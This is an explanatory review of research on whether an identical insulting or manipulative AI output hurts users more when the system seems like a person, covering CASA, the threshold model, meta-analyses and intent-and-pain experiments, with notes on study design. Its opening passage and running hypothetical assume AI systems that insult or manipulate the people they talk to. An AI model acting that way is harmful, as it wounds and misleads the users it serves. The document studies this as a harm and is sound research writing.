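# Does Perceived Personhood Amplify the Harm of an Identical AI Output?

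## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Conversational AI systems sometimes produce text that insults, criticises, rejects or manipulates the person reading it. Such text may do more harm when the system seems like a person. The variable of interest, perceived personhood, is the degree to which a user treats or describes a source as someone with a mind, whatever the source really is. The question matters to the companies that build these systems because they choose each system's persona (its name, voice, manner and self-description). Some also train their models to have stable traits and values, which developers call character training.

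Suppose three students hand in the same essay and get back the same sentence: "You are not bright enough for this course, and your classmates can tell." The college has told Ines that a teaching assistant wrote it. Tom hears it from Maya, an AI tutor with a warm voice, and he knows that Maya is software. Ruth reads it in the output box of a marking program with no name and little personality. Ines may be hurt the most and Ruth the least, as one would guess, but the three cases differ in more than one respect, and researchers often fail to separate the differences.

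### Label, cues and the mind a user infers

The source label is what people are told about who produced a message. Ines is told "a human", and the other two students are told "a machine". The label need not be true. A program may have written Ines's sentence too, and an experimenter who wants identical words may arrange this.

Tom and Ruth share a label but differ in humanlike cues, the features that make a machine seem like a person even to someone who knows it is a machine. For robots, *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) lists faces, human rather than digitised voices, personal names, speech rather than beeps, and legs. In a chatbot, many of the cues are in the wording. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing AI responses, lists nine, including references to a personal history, expressed desires, emotional language, empathy and validation of the user's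 opinions.

Each student also infers what kind of mind the source has, and neither the label nor the cues determine that inference. Tom may think of Maya as autocomplete with a pleasant voice, while Ruth may be convinced that the marking program means to harm her. Attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism, and people differ in how readily they do it. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) makes the related point that humanlike language affects people differently and need not reflect any real cognitive ability in the system. Researchers can assign labels and cues at random, but not the inference itself. They can measure it with a questionnaire or push it in one direction, for example by telling participants that the source acted on purpose.

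A study that compared Ines with Ruth would change the label and the cues together, so we could not tell which mattered. In *It doesn't matter what you are!*, von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) varied them separately, which gave four groups. They told participants that either a human or a program controlled an on-screen character, and independently had the character either respond to what participants were saying or show no behaviour. The paper uses "agency" to mean human control of the character, whereas in the psychology of mind perception the word means a capacity that an observer ascribes to a source, which can be high even for a program.

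Labels can also change what people believe about the rest of a scenario, a problem that political scientists have analyzed in more detail than psychologists of technology have. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe it in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. For example, respondents who are told that a country is "a democracy" become more likely to place it in Europe, so any difference in their answers may come from where they think the country is. Similarly, if Ines is told that a teaching assistant wrote the sentence, she may also conclude that the assistant knows the course, that other staff will hear of it, and that it could affect her grade. All of these beliefs could hurt her even if she never thinks about the assistant's mind.

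Researchers can specify some of these details, for example by telling everyone that the comment is private and carries no marks, but Dafoe and colleagues found that this held constant only the specified beliefs and those closely tied to them. Telling people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Asking participants directly about their background beliefs is a useful check on whether the label has shifted them.

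### Hurt, wrong and influence

"Harm" covers at least three outcomes here. Ines may feel hurt, she may judge that someone has wronged her, and she may change what she believes or does, for example by deciding that she really is stupid or by dropping the course.

These do not always occur together. Yam and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which someone steps on your toe in a crowded subway. If it was an accident, you are only annoyed. If you learn that the person did it deliberately, the pressure on your toe is the same, but the experience is worse and you now have a grievance. The accident hurts you without wronging you. A skilled manipulator can wrong a victim who feels fine. Influence can also occur without hurt or wrong. Ruth, for example, may shrug off the marking program's rudeness, feel no resentment towards it, and still pick an easier course.

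The wording of a questionnaire matters a good deal. An item such as "the tutor was rude to me" measures how the student judges the tutor, not how the student feels, and a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the other.

### Perceived agency and perceived experience

Accounts of mind perception usually distinguish two capacities that an observer can ascribe to a source. Perceived agency is the ascribed capacity to plan and act on purpose, and perceived experience is the ascribed capacity to feel pain, pleasure and emotion.

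The division between experience and agency comes from a survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In 2,399 completed questionnaires, people compared thirteen characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each questionnaire covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. The eighteen capacities fell into two clusters. Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

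The clusters correlated with different moral judgements, roughly agency with whether a character can be blamed and experience with whether it can be wronged. Judgements of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death had a correlation of 0.82 with its agency and 0.22 with its experience. Judgements of how painful it would be to harm the character had a correlation of 0.85 with its experience and 0.26 with its agency.

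Perceived agency seems the most likely reason that an insult from an AI would hurt more. Yam and colleagues argue that people use agency to interpret criticism. A critic with little agency seems merely to convey facts, while one with a lot may be conveying facts, trying to hurt, or both. They give experience little weight, arguing that an offender's capacity to feel hardly affects moral judgements of what it did. That seems reasonable for blame but less obviously right for hurt, because contempt is a feeling, and a student who thinks Maya cannot feel anything has no reason to think that Maya despises him.

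The agency measure is also imprecise. A chatbot displays memory, communication and something like thought whenever it answers a question, so a user could rate it high on agency without supposing that it meant any harm.

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) called it premature to conclude that people think about minds along two dimensions, because the scheme may describe how people see differences between characters rather than how they think about mental life in general. Researchers still use it, and *Human nature in a virtual world* (2025) applies it to avatars. The two dimensions are useful for sorting out blame and hurt, as long as we don't treat them as a complete account of what people mean by a mind.

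### What a fair test needs

A fair test holds the words constant, which is hard because many cues of personhood are themselves words. If Maya's version begins "It makes me sad to tell you this", Tom has read a different message from Ruth's. It is safer to put the cues around the insult, in the name, the face and the greeting, and leave its wording unchanged. Voice is still a problem, because a cruel remark in a warm voice can sound sarcastic.

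The test also needs random assignment. Lonely people are more inclined to see humanness in things that are not human, as Yam and colleagues note from earlier research, and they may take any criticism harder. A survey could therefore find that people who already regard their chatbot as someone take its criticism harder than people who do not, even if regarding it that way did not add to the harm. Random assignment spreads lonely people roughly evenly across the conditions.

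Finally, some participants must get harmless output. Experimenters forget this requirement most easily, and the example below shows the problem with leaving it out. The figures are invented average ratings of hurt on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Invented figures | Machinelike source | Humanlike source | Difference between sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless output | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Harmful output | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
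| Rise due to harmful output | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Amplification means that the gap between the effects of harmful and harmless output is larger when the source seems more like a person. The humanlike source was 0.8 points worse when it gave insults, but it was also 0.3 points worse when its output was harmless, perhaps because having anything person-like look at one's essay is slightly uncomfortable. Subtracting that difference leaves an amplification of (4.8 − 2.3) − (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.5, which statisticians call an interaction. A researcher who tested only insults might attribute all 0.8 points to amplification.

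The 0.8 is also a real difference. It measures how much worse off a student is when the insult comes from the humanlike source, and a designer may well care about that. But it does not show that humanlikeness makes harmful words in particular more harmful.

The machinelike column also involves some perceived personhood, so the comparison is between more and less of it. According to the computers as social actors (CASA) thesis, people apply social rules to any machine that shows even minimal social cues, and a marking program that writes full sentences shows some.

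To show that perceived personhood amplifies the harm, a study needs to test the difference between the two effects directly. Suppose a researcher finds that an insult hurts significantly when it comes from Maya but not when it comes from the marking program. This doesn't establish that Maya makes it worse, because the two results may be almost identical, with one just inside the threshold of significance and the other just outside. The mistake is common even in leading journals. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles from such journals and found 157 in which the mistake could have been made, of which 79 made it.

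Even a correctly tested interaction depends on the scale. In the invented figures, harmful output multiplies hurt by 2.0 with the machinelike source and by about 2.1 with the humanlike one, so the amplification seen in points nearly disappears in proportions. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) show that such reversals are common, and that rating scales are especially prone to a version of the problem because answers bunch at the ends. If many students would have rated Maya's insult at 8 or 9 but had to stop at 7, the study will understate amplification. Bunching at the bottom overstates it by squeezing together the two harmless conditions, making a constant difference between the sources look like one that grows with the insult.

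### Reading the numbers

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into a standardised effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The usual symbols are *d* and *g*, which includes a correction for small samples. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The conversion can mislead because the same raw difference can produce different effect sizes. As the textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* illustrates, a half-point difference on a seven-point scale gives *d* = 0.25 if the standard deviation is 2 and *d* = 0.5 if it is 1. Two groups' scores can also overlap a lot even when their averages differ. At *d* = 0.43, the median for published effects in psychology according to the same chapter, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group only about 62 per cent of the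 time.

The total effect is the whole difference in an outcome between two conditions. Here, it is the 0.8 points that the humanlike source adds to the hurt of an insult. An indirect effect is the part of that difference that statistically runs through a measured intermediate variable. Suppose the humanlike source scores one point higher on perceived agency, and each extra point of agency is associated with 0.4 points more hurt. The indirect effect through agency is then 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 points, and the remaining 0.4 points come through other routes.

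The other routes can also reduce the hurt. If students like Maya better, and liking takes 0.4 points off the hurt, the total effect is zero while the indirect effect through agency is still 0.4. A paper could truthfully report that humanlike cues increase hurt "via perceived agency" even though the students who met Maya were no more hurt than the others. A designer deciding whether to give a tutor a name and a voice needs the total effect.

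The indirect effect is also the less secure causal claim of the two. The coin toss randomizes who meets Maya, but not how much agency each student perceives. Suspicious students may be quicker both to read intentions into software and to take offence. An effect of suspicion would then appear in the analysis as an effect of perceived agency.

However, a non-significant total effect does not necessarily mean that the effect is zero. *Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* reports that a test of the total effect can have far less power than a test of the indirect effect, even when the two effects are the same size.

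A null result in a small sample does not show that two sources are equally hurtful, although Lakens (2017) complains in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often read it that way. For the invented amplification of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2 and 50 people in each of the four groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.6. That is compatible with no amplification, with a large amount, and with humanlike sources reducing the hurt. With 500 people in each group, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. Interactions take large samples to detect because the estimate combines the sampling error of all four group averages.

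To support a claim of no difference, researchers have to state in advance the smallest difference worth caring about, then show that the data rule out anything larger. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, from the same textbook as *Effect Sizes*, works through a case in which two groups differ in mood by 0.32 points and anything under half a point counts as too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the data are inconclusive because they are compatible with both no difference and a difference of more than half a point. With 200 per group and the same averages, the data rule out both, so the groups do differ, but by too little to matter. Anyone who claims that Maya's warm voice makes no difference to an insult needs that kind of result, including a figure for how much extra hurt would have counted.

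## Do people react to machines as they do to people?

The best-known answer is that people do, mostly without noticing. Reeves and Nass (1996) defended the CASA thesis in their book *The Media Equation*, drawing on thirty-five studies. They took established results about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and reran the experiments. For example, if people like those who flatter them, they should also like a computer that flatters them.

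Reeves and Nass argued that these reactions are automatic. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell people from convincing imitations. Someone watching a frightening film can keep repeating that it is only a film, but this takes effort and is hard to sustain. Reeves and Nass thought the same was true of reminding oneself that a computer is not a person.

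In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", without mistaking computers for humans. They reserved the word "anthropomorphism" for the belief that an object is human, which they considered rare. If they are right, Tom can sincerely describe Maya as software and still treat her as someone with a mind. Asking him whether he sees Maya as a person would then reveal little about how he will react to an insult.

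### The politeness experiment

If a teacher asks what you thought of her class, you will probably be kinder than if someone else asks. In the most famous test, Reeves and Nass examined whether people extend the same courtesy to a computer.

Twenty-two people came to the laboratory one at a time and sat at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one, participants reported how much they already knew. They believed their answers affected what came next, but everyone received the same facts in the same order. They then took a test, received a score, and saw a message stating that the computer had done a great job. Finally, they rated the session on adjectives that included "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Half did this on the computer that had taught them, and half on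 a different computer across the room.

Those who stayed at the first computer gave higher ratings on twenty of the twenty-two adjectives. Their ratings also varied less, which would fit politeness, since honest opinions differ more than compliments do. Reeves and Nass found the same when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer and when the computers used recorded speech. Speech made people no more polite than text did. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports a text study and a voice study, each with 30 participants.

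Reeves and Nass considered several other explanations. The participants presumably knew that the machine had no feelings, since all of them used computers daily and many could program. None guessed that the study was about politeness, and all denied having softened their ratings. None reported thinking about a programmer, whose feelings they might have wanted to spare. Those who used two computers also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness towards that person should have raised the ratings they gave on either machine.

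The evidence that the response is automatic is weaker. The denials suggest that people did not know why their ratings were higher, but the experiment did not test whether the effect gets stronger when people are distracted or weaker when they try to resist it. The experiment also had no human tutor for comparison, so it can show that people apply a social rule to computers, but not that the rule affects them as strongly as it does with other people. Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded from its generally small effects that social reactions to computers are consistent but weaker than reactions to people.

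Grekin and colleagues describe an experiment that is closer to the present question because it measured how a computer's words made people feel. During a guessing game, a computer displayed praise for participants' suggestions. The experimenters told some participants that the praise was preprogrammed and unrelated to their suggestions. These participants still felt better than those who saw a neutral message, and their responses did not differ from those of participants who thought the praise was sincere. An insult that people know nobody meant can presumably hurt them too, although the experiment did not test insults.

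### What the theories predict for an insult

The main alternative to CASA is the threshold model of social influence, which Jim Blascovich and colleagues developed for virtual reality. In virtual reality, a character controlled by a person (an avatar) can look identical to one controlled by a program (an agent). According to the model, as summarised in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), people's automatic reactions are the same to both, but their deliberate social responses are stronger when they believe they are dealing with a human, provided that the two characters behave equally realistically. In this model, the threshold is the point at which a character begins to influence people socially, and realistic behaviour can help a program reach it.

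In its strict form, CASA predicts that Ines, Tom and Ruth will feel about equally hurt, because even the marking program has enough social cues to bring out the full social response. Maya's voice should add little, just as recorded speech added little to politeness. The strict form therefore gives little support to the claim that a persona makes an insult worse. That claim needs a weaker version of the thesis, in which more cues bring stronger responses.

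The threshold model predicts the same initial hurt for all three students, but more resentment and brooding from Ines, who has reason to wonder what the assistant thinks of her. Tom might resent and brood almost as much as Ines if Maya behaves realistically enough. This is difficult to test because hurt can involve both automatic and deliberate reactions. The initial hurt may be automatic, while going over the remark all evening is not, and a questionnaire completed ten minutes later will pick up some of both.

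Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing these predictions, but with domineering remarks instead of insults. They had 130 undergraduates discuss, by text, how to rank twelve items for survival in a desert. Some participants believed their partner was a student in the next room and others believed it was a computer program, but all of them received scripted replies. The partner either made tentative suggestions, such as that the flashlight should "maybe" go higher, or gave orders, such as "Put it higher." The researchers had chosen participants who were either particularly assertive or particularly unassertive.

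The label made a large difference to how people replied. Participants who thought they were talking to a person made an average of 11.9 remarks about the relationship, friendly or hostile, compared with 2.8 among those who thought it was a program. Assertive participants who believed a person was ordering them about averaged nearly three hostile remarks, while most other groups averaged fewer than one. Yet participants rated the domineering partner as about equally assertive under both labels, so they noticed the program's bossiness even though they did not fight back.

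The design has most of what a fair test needs: fixed wording under both labels, random assignment, a milder script for comparison and a direct test of the interaction. The study counts against the strict form of CASA, but its result for hostility only narrowly passed the usual threshold of significance, and it concerns retaliation rather than hurt. Since there was little point in being sarcastic to a computer program in 2003, participants may have been as annoyed with the program as with a person but kept it to themselves.

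### The politeness effect thirty years later

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, using the original scripts. In the original study, which had about ten people in each condition, ratings averaged 5.6 when participants gave them on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when they used a different one. In Heyselaar's study, ratings averaged 5.7 on both (*d* = −0.03). They were also no more uniform on the computer that had done the teaching.

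Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a machine that commented on their answers would have been a novelty. This may be right, but Heyselaar found only that the effect was absent in 2022, not that it had faded. The test statistic reported in the original study implies a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a politeness effect. Small studies that reach significance often exaggerate the effect, and this one may have too. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, had already reported that people are not polite to small computers, which were presumably still fairly new then.

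The replication leaves open the possibility of a small effect. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.31, which rules out anything like the original result but not a small amount of politeness. Heyselaar notes that people now tend to assume computers share data. Some participants may have thought the first computer would receive their ratings wherever they entered them, and so been polite in both conditions.

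People may still respond socially to chatbots. The politeness experiment was striking because the researchers had removed almost every humanlike cue. The text referred to "this computer" rather than "I" and expressed no emotion. A modern chatbot uses the first person, answers whatever the user types and often sounds sympathetic. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites Heyselaar's result but still predicts that CASA will hold for language models, partly because they are new and partly because their social cues are richer. This is a prediction rather than a finding, and it may not hold for long if it depends on novelty.

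Experiments with language models suggest that at least some social rules carry over to machines. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave computers dominant or submissive "personalities" and tested whether 48 people would show the usual preference for partners like themselves. They concluded that people respond to such personalities as they would to similar human ones. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026) reports a similar, preregistered experiment with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers used each participant's answers to a personality questionnaire to prompt one version of the model to imitate the participant's personality and another to imitate its exact opposite. Participants talked to both and then answered questions about how drawn they felt to each. This is a good test of whether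 resemblance matters with an AI, but it cannot show whether resemblance matters as much as it does between people, because it only compares one version of an AI with another.

### What hundreds of comparisons show

Researchers have to compare human and artificial partners directly to find out how strong the reactions are. *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies that did this with virtual characters and found that avatars had more social influence than agents. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the analysis combined perceptions, feelings, task performance and physiological responses into one measure of influence. We therefore can't tell from the average whether a human label makes people more hurt, more inclined to blame or easier to persuade.

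Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) analysed outcomes separately across 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants. Believing that a human controlled the character increased participants' sense of being with someone (*g* = 0.65) and improved their opinion of the character (*g* = 0.30), but had no detectable effect on how they behaved towards it. They interpret this as support for the threshold model, treating perceptions as deliberate responses and behaviour as automatic. However, behaviour is often deliberate, and some kinds differ between human and artificial partners.

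The broadest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found 162 studies and could pool results from 146 of them, published between 2003 and 2024. In each study, people dealt one-to-one with a partner they believed to be human or artificial, or imagined doing so. The two partners had the same role and performed equally well, so the differences in people's reactions do not arise simply because the machine was worse at its job. However, the partners could differ in voice and appearance, so many comparisons change humanlike cues along with the source label.

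The table shows some of the 23 responses that Zhou and colleagues analysed. A negative number means people showed less of the response with an artificial partner.

| Response | Average difference (*g*) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
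| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant feeling | −0.23 | −0.57 to 0.12 | 10 |
| Trust, as people report it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust, as people act on it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment, such as taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |

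The three kinds of harm therefore look different. People hold artificial partners less responsible for what happens, which suggests they would also feel less wronged by them. But they rely on artificial partners and adapt to them about as much as they do with humans, so there is less reason to expect a machine's influence to be weaker. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 327 studies of customers, who tended to think less well of robots, chatbots and algorithms than of human staff but chose them and bought from them about as readily.

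The measure closest to hurt is how pleasant or unpleasant the encounter felt, and the result for it is uncertain. The interval ranges from encounters with artificial partners being half a standard deviation less pleasant to their being slightly more pleasant, so it includes no difference. Zhou and colleagues' Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for a difference against the evidence for none, was also inconclusive.

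Neither theory predicts this pattern very well. Strict CASA cannot easily explain why people are less generous to artificial partners, for instance in dictator games, where one player decides how to split a sum of money. The threshold model cannot easily explain trust, because people often decide quite deliberately whether to rely on a partner, yet their decision hardly depends on whether the partner is human. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value artificial partners as much as human ones for what they can do, but less for their own sake. Generosity and guilt require somebody whose interests matter, while trust and coordination require only a partner who is good at the task.

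On that account, seeing a mind behind an insult may or may not affect how much it hurts, depending on how the person reads it. If Ruth reads the marking program's sentence as an assessment of her ability, it will hurt to the extent that she thinks the program is competent, whether or not she sees a mind behind it. If Ines reads the same sentence as contempt, how much it hurts will depend on whether she sees a mind behind it.

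### Imagined and real encounters

Some of these gaps depend heavily on how researchers ran the studies. In the nine online studies that asked people to imagine an encounter, participants assigned much less responsibility to artificial partners than to human ones (*g* = −0.63). In the three laboratory studies with real-time encounters, the difference was −0.19 and not significant. Ratings of qualities such as rapport and empathy follow the same pattern, with a gap of −0.71 in imagined encounters and 0.08 in real ones.

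Zhou and colleagues describe the responsibility gap as disappearing in real-time studies, but three studies are too few to show that. The interval runs from −0.59 to 0.21, so the true gap could be nearly as large as in the imagined encounters. All the imagined encounters also took place online and all the real ones in a laboratory, so the difference in results could be due to the setting rather than to imagination. Imagination might still exaggerate the gap, because someone who reads that a chatbot has insulted a student, and has to say how they would feel, may report what they think about chatbots in general, while someone whom a chatbot has just insulted can report an actual feeling.

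People found artificial partners considerably less likeable than humans when the two looked different (−0.54), but almost as likeable when they looked the same (−0.06). This suggests that much of the dislike comes from appearance rather than the label "artificial", although the studies that matched appearance may also have differed in other ways. People also saw artificial partners as having far less agency than humans face to face (−1.25), but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they talked through a computer (−0.37). The second figure is more relevant to chatbots, which people mostly use on a screen.

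Zhou and colleagues' averages show that people see less agency in artificial partners, which is only the first step in the argument that perceived agency makes an insult hurt more. The averages do not show that an insult from an artificial partner hurts less as a result. Even the finding about agency may be out of date, since none of the generative AI studies the reviewers found met their criteria. Most of the artificial partners in the review used older machine learning or fixed rules, or had a hidden human operator, and most encounters were one-time.

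The bigger problem is that few of the studies involved harmful output. Participants mostly played games, received lessons or customer service, or talked. Suppose knowing a partner is artificial halves whatever people feel, so that a compliment rated +2 falls to +1 and an insult rated −2 rises to −1. Participants would then find the artificial partner less pleasant than the human one in friendly encounters, but more pleasant when insulted. An average over both kinds of study could be close to zero even if knowing the partner was artificial had a large effect. An average mainly over friendly encounters could be negative, as this one is, even if insults from machines hurt less.

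Zhou and colleagues come closest to separating the two when they compare cooperative and oppositional encounters. When the partners had opposing goals, people were more satisfied with an artificial partner than with a human one (*g* = 0.49, from six studies). When they were cooperating, there was no significant difference (*g* = −0.08). Perhaps losing to a machine is less humiliating, or there is less tension when nobody on the other side wants to win. Either would fit the idea that unpleasant encounters hurt somewhat less with a machine. But opponents in a game don't usually insult each other, and people can be satisfied with an encounter that still hurt them.

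## Does believing there is a mind behind an event change how it feels?

The usual argument for amplification is short:

1. The same event feels worse when the victim thinks someone intended it.
2. Humanlike sources seem more capable of intending things.
3. So harmful output feels worse when it comes from a humanlike source.

Testing the claim about humanlike sources requires experiments with machines, such as those Yam and colleagues ran using robot supervisors. The claim about intent concerns people in general, and psychologists have tested it mainly by giving participants electric shocks.

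Even if both claims are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a source that can intend harm may not have intended it this time. Tom could believe that Maya has a rich mind and still decide that her remark was a blunder.

### Shocks that someone meant to give

*The Sting of Intentional Pain* (Gray and Wegner, 2008) reports the best-known test. In a laboratory, each of 48 participants met a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two then went to separate rooms, and the participant did a series of small tasks, such as matching colours and judging the pitch of tones. In one task, the participant received a very brief electric shock to the wrist and rated it on a seven-point scale from "not at all uncomfortable" to "extremely uncomfortable". The experimenters had set the voltage at a level each person found very uncomfortable.

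On each trial, the participant's screen showed two possible tasks, and the partner supposedly chose between them. In one group, the partner chose the shock whenever it was an option. In the other, the partner chose the pitch task, but participants knew that the computer was swapping the choices without the partner's knowledge, so they got the shock anyway. Everyone saw both the partner's choice and the coming task in advance, so unintended shocks were no more surprising than intended ones.

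Gray and Wegner dropped four people who were suspicious and one who had not followed the instructions. The remaining 43 rated intended shocks at 3.62 on average and unintended ones at 3.00 (*p* = .03). The difference is fairly large, at about 0.68 standard deviations, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.2 points on the scale, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

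Both groups began with practice shocks from a computer, which they rated about equally. After that, the unintended shocks bothered people less and less, as repeated pain usually does, while the intended ones kept hurting as much as before. Gray and Wegner tested whether the two groups' ratings had changed differently over time, and they had (*p* = .02). So intent may do less to sharpen pain than to stop it from fading. If insults work the same way, one cruel sentence might hurt Tom about as much as Ruth, and Maya's apparent intentions would matter only if the insults continued for weeks.

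A person made the choice in both groups, so the experiment tests the effect of intent, not the effect of having a mind behind the event. The practice shocks came from a computer, but everyone received them first, so comparing them with the later shocks would confuse the effect of the source with the effect of repetition.

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication. That is a serious gap because the result comes from 43 people, and the politeness effect did not appear when Heyselaar repeated that experiment with a larger sample.

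### Kind and unkind intentions

*The Power of Good Intentions* (Gray, 2012), from the same line of research, is the closest thing to a replication. It used much the same procedure but added a third group, whose partner gave shocks on purpose but meant well. Participants in this group heard that the experimenters had misled the partner into thinking each shock would earn the participant a ticket for a $50 lottery.

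Gray analysed the ratings of 72 people, after excluding twelve who had seen through the deception. The average rating was 4.48 for malicious shocks, 4.23 for accidental ones and 3.95 for kindly meant ones, adjusting for how people had rated the practice shocks. The paper reports that all three averages differ significantly from one another, but its standard errors clearly support only the difference between malicious and kindly meant shocks. The 0.25-point difference between malicious and accidental shocks is about one and a half times its standard error, and a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be significant. The original experiment made this same comparison and found a difference more than twice as large.

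Gray also asked participants whether their partner had intended the shocks and whether the partner had their best interests at heart. In an analysis that included both answers, perceived goodwill predicted less pain, but perceived intent did not predict pain. This suggests, as Gray puts it, that the mind encodes whether an intention is kind or cruel, not merely whether there is one. But goodwill cannot be the whole explanation. Participants credited the accidental partner, who had tried to spare them, with at least as much goodwill as the partner with the lottery tickets, yet the accidental shocks did not hurt less.

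*Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015) found that people rated electric shocks as less intense when another person had been generous to them, but no more intense when that person had been selfish. One person decided how to divide 24 shocks with a stranger in another room. The stranger then received their share from a few of these divisions, along with identical numbers of shocks set by chance. When the decider had taken 18 shocks and left six, the 25 recipients rated the six as 0.65 points less intense, on a ten-point scale, than six set by chance. When the decider had taken six and left 18, recipients rated the 18 almost the same as 18 set by chance. The confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point.

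Story and colleagues suggest that 18 shocks may already have been so unpleasant that selfishness could add little. Selfishness may also be too mild a motive to make the shocks feel worse. Someone who leaves a stranger with most of the shocks probably wants to avoid pain, whereas the malicious partner in Gray's experiment had no apparent reason for choosing shocks except to cause pain.

Given these results, it is safer to say that an event feels worse when the victim thinks someone meant it unkindly. A source that is capable of malice is usually capable of kindness too. Suppose Maya tells Tom that his essay has no argument. If her warm manner convinces him that she is trying to help, the criticism could hurt less than the same words from Ruth's marking program. An insult is much harder to interpret as kind, so the argument that perceived personhood amplifies harm is stronger for insults than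 for criticism.

Gray also compared a person with a computer directly, using a pleasant experience. Sixteen people sat against a massage pad and received eighteen three-second massages. A partner had supposedly chosen nine of them, and a computer had picked the other nine at random. Participants rated the partner's massages at 4.72 out of 7 for pleasure and the computer's at 4.44, a small but significant difference. Gray had excluded two people who felt uneasy about their partner, reasoning that they might not find a massage from that person pleasant.

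People may have rated the partner's massages higher to be polite. They knew that the partner would not see their ratings, but Gray accepts that politeness can be a reflex. Politeness could also explain the result of another of the experiments, in which 87 people ate identical sweets that came with a note from whoever had supposedly picked them. People who got a kind note rated the sweet as sweeter than those whose note read "Whatever. I don't care. I just picked randomly." The two groups reported the same mood, so mood does not explain the difference.

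Gray proposes a good way to find out: tell some people about the intention before the experience, and others afterwards but before they rate it. Learning about the intention afterwards can't change the experience itself, but politeness can still affect the rating. The same method would work for insults. An experimenter could tell half the students before they read the sentence that a teaching assistant wrote it, and tell the rest after they read it but before they say how they felt.

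### How bystanders estimate the damage

Ames and Fiske (2013) found in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* that people also judge identical harms to others as worse when someone intended them. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment had cut employees' pay. Those who learned that the executive had done it on purpose, to make the staff work harder, thought the cut did more damage to employees and their families than did those who thought it was a mistake.

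This could be a reasonable inference, since employees with a scheming boss have more to worry about than one pay packet. That explanation fits the experiments on a water shortage less well. Participants watched a series of costs appear on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies, and then estimated the total. People who believed that a drought had caused the shortage came within about $100 of the right answer, while those who believed that a man had diverted the water overestimated by about $2,200. The bias remained when participants were offered money for accuracy, and when they had a separate space for the damages they wanted to impose as punishment.

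Legal training does not seem to remove the effect of intent either. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and laypeople all rated intentional harms as more severe than equivalent accidental ones. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, who rated accidental harms as less severe than laypeople did but rated intentional harms about the same.

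Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) offer one explanation for why intent would inflate an estimate of damage. They argue that people think of a moral wrong as having two parts, someone who intends harm and someone who suffers it, so seeing one may lead people to infer the other. For example, those who consider flag burning immoral tend to think that it causes somebody pain. Ames and Fiske favour a more specific explanation, that people who want to blame someone exaggerate the damage to justify the blame. In their statistical analysis, this motivation accounted for the whole effect, but nobody randomized how much each participant wanted to blame, so the analysis can't establish that the motivation caused the exaggeration. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske acknowledge that researchers usually infer the motivation from other judgements,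 and introduce ways to measure it directly.

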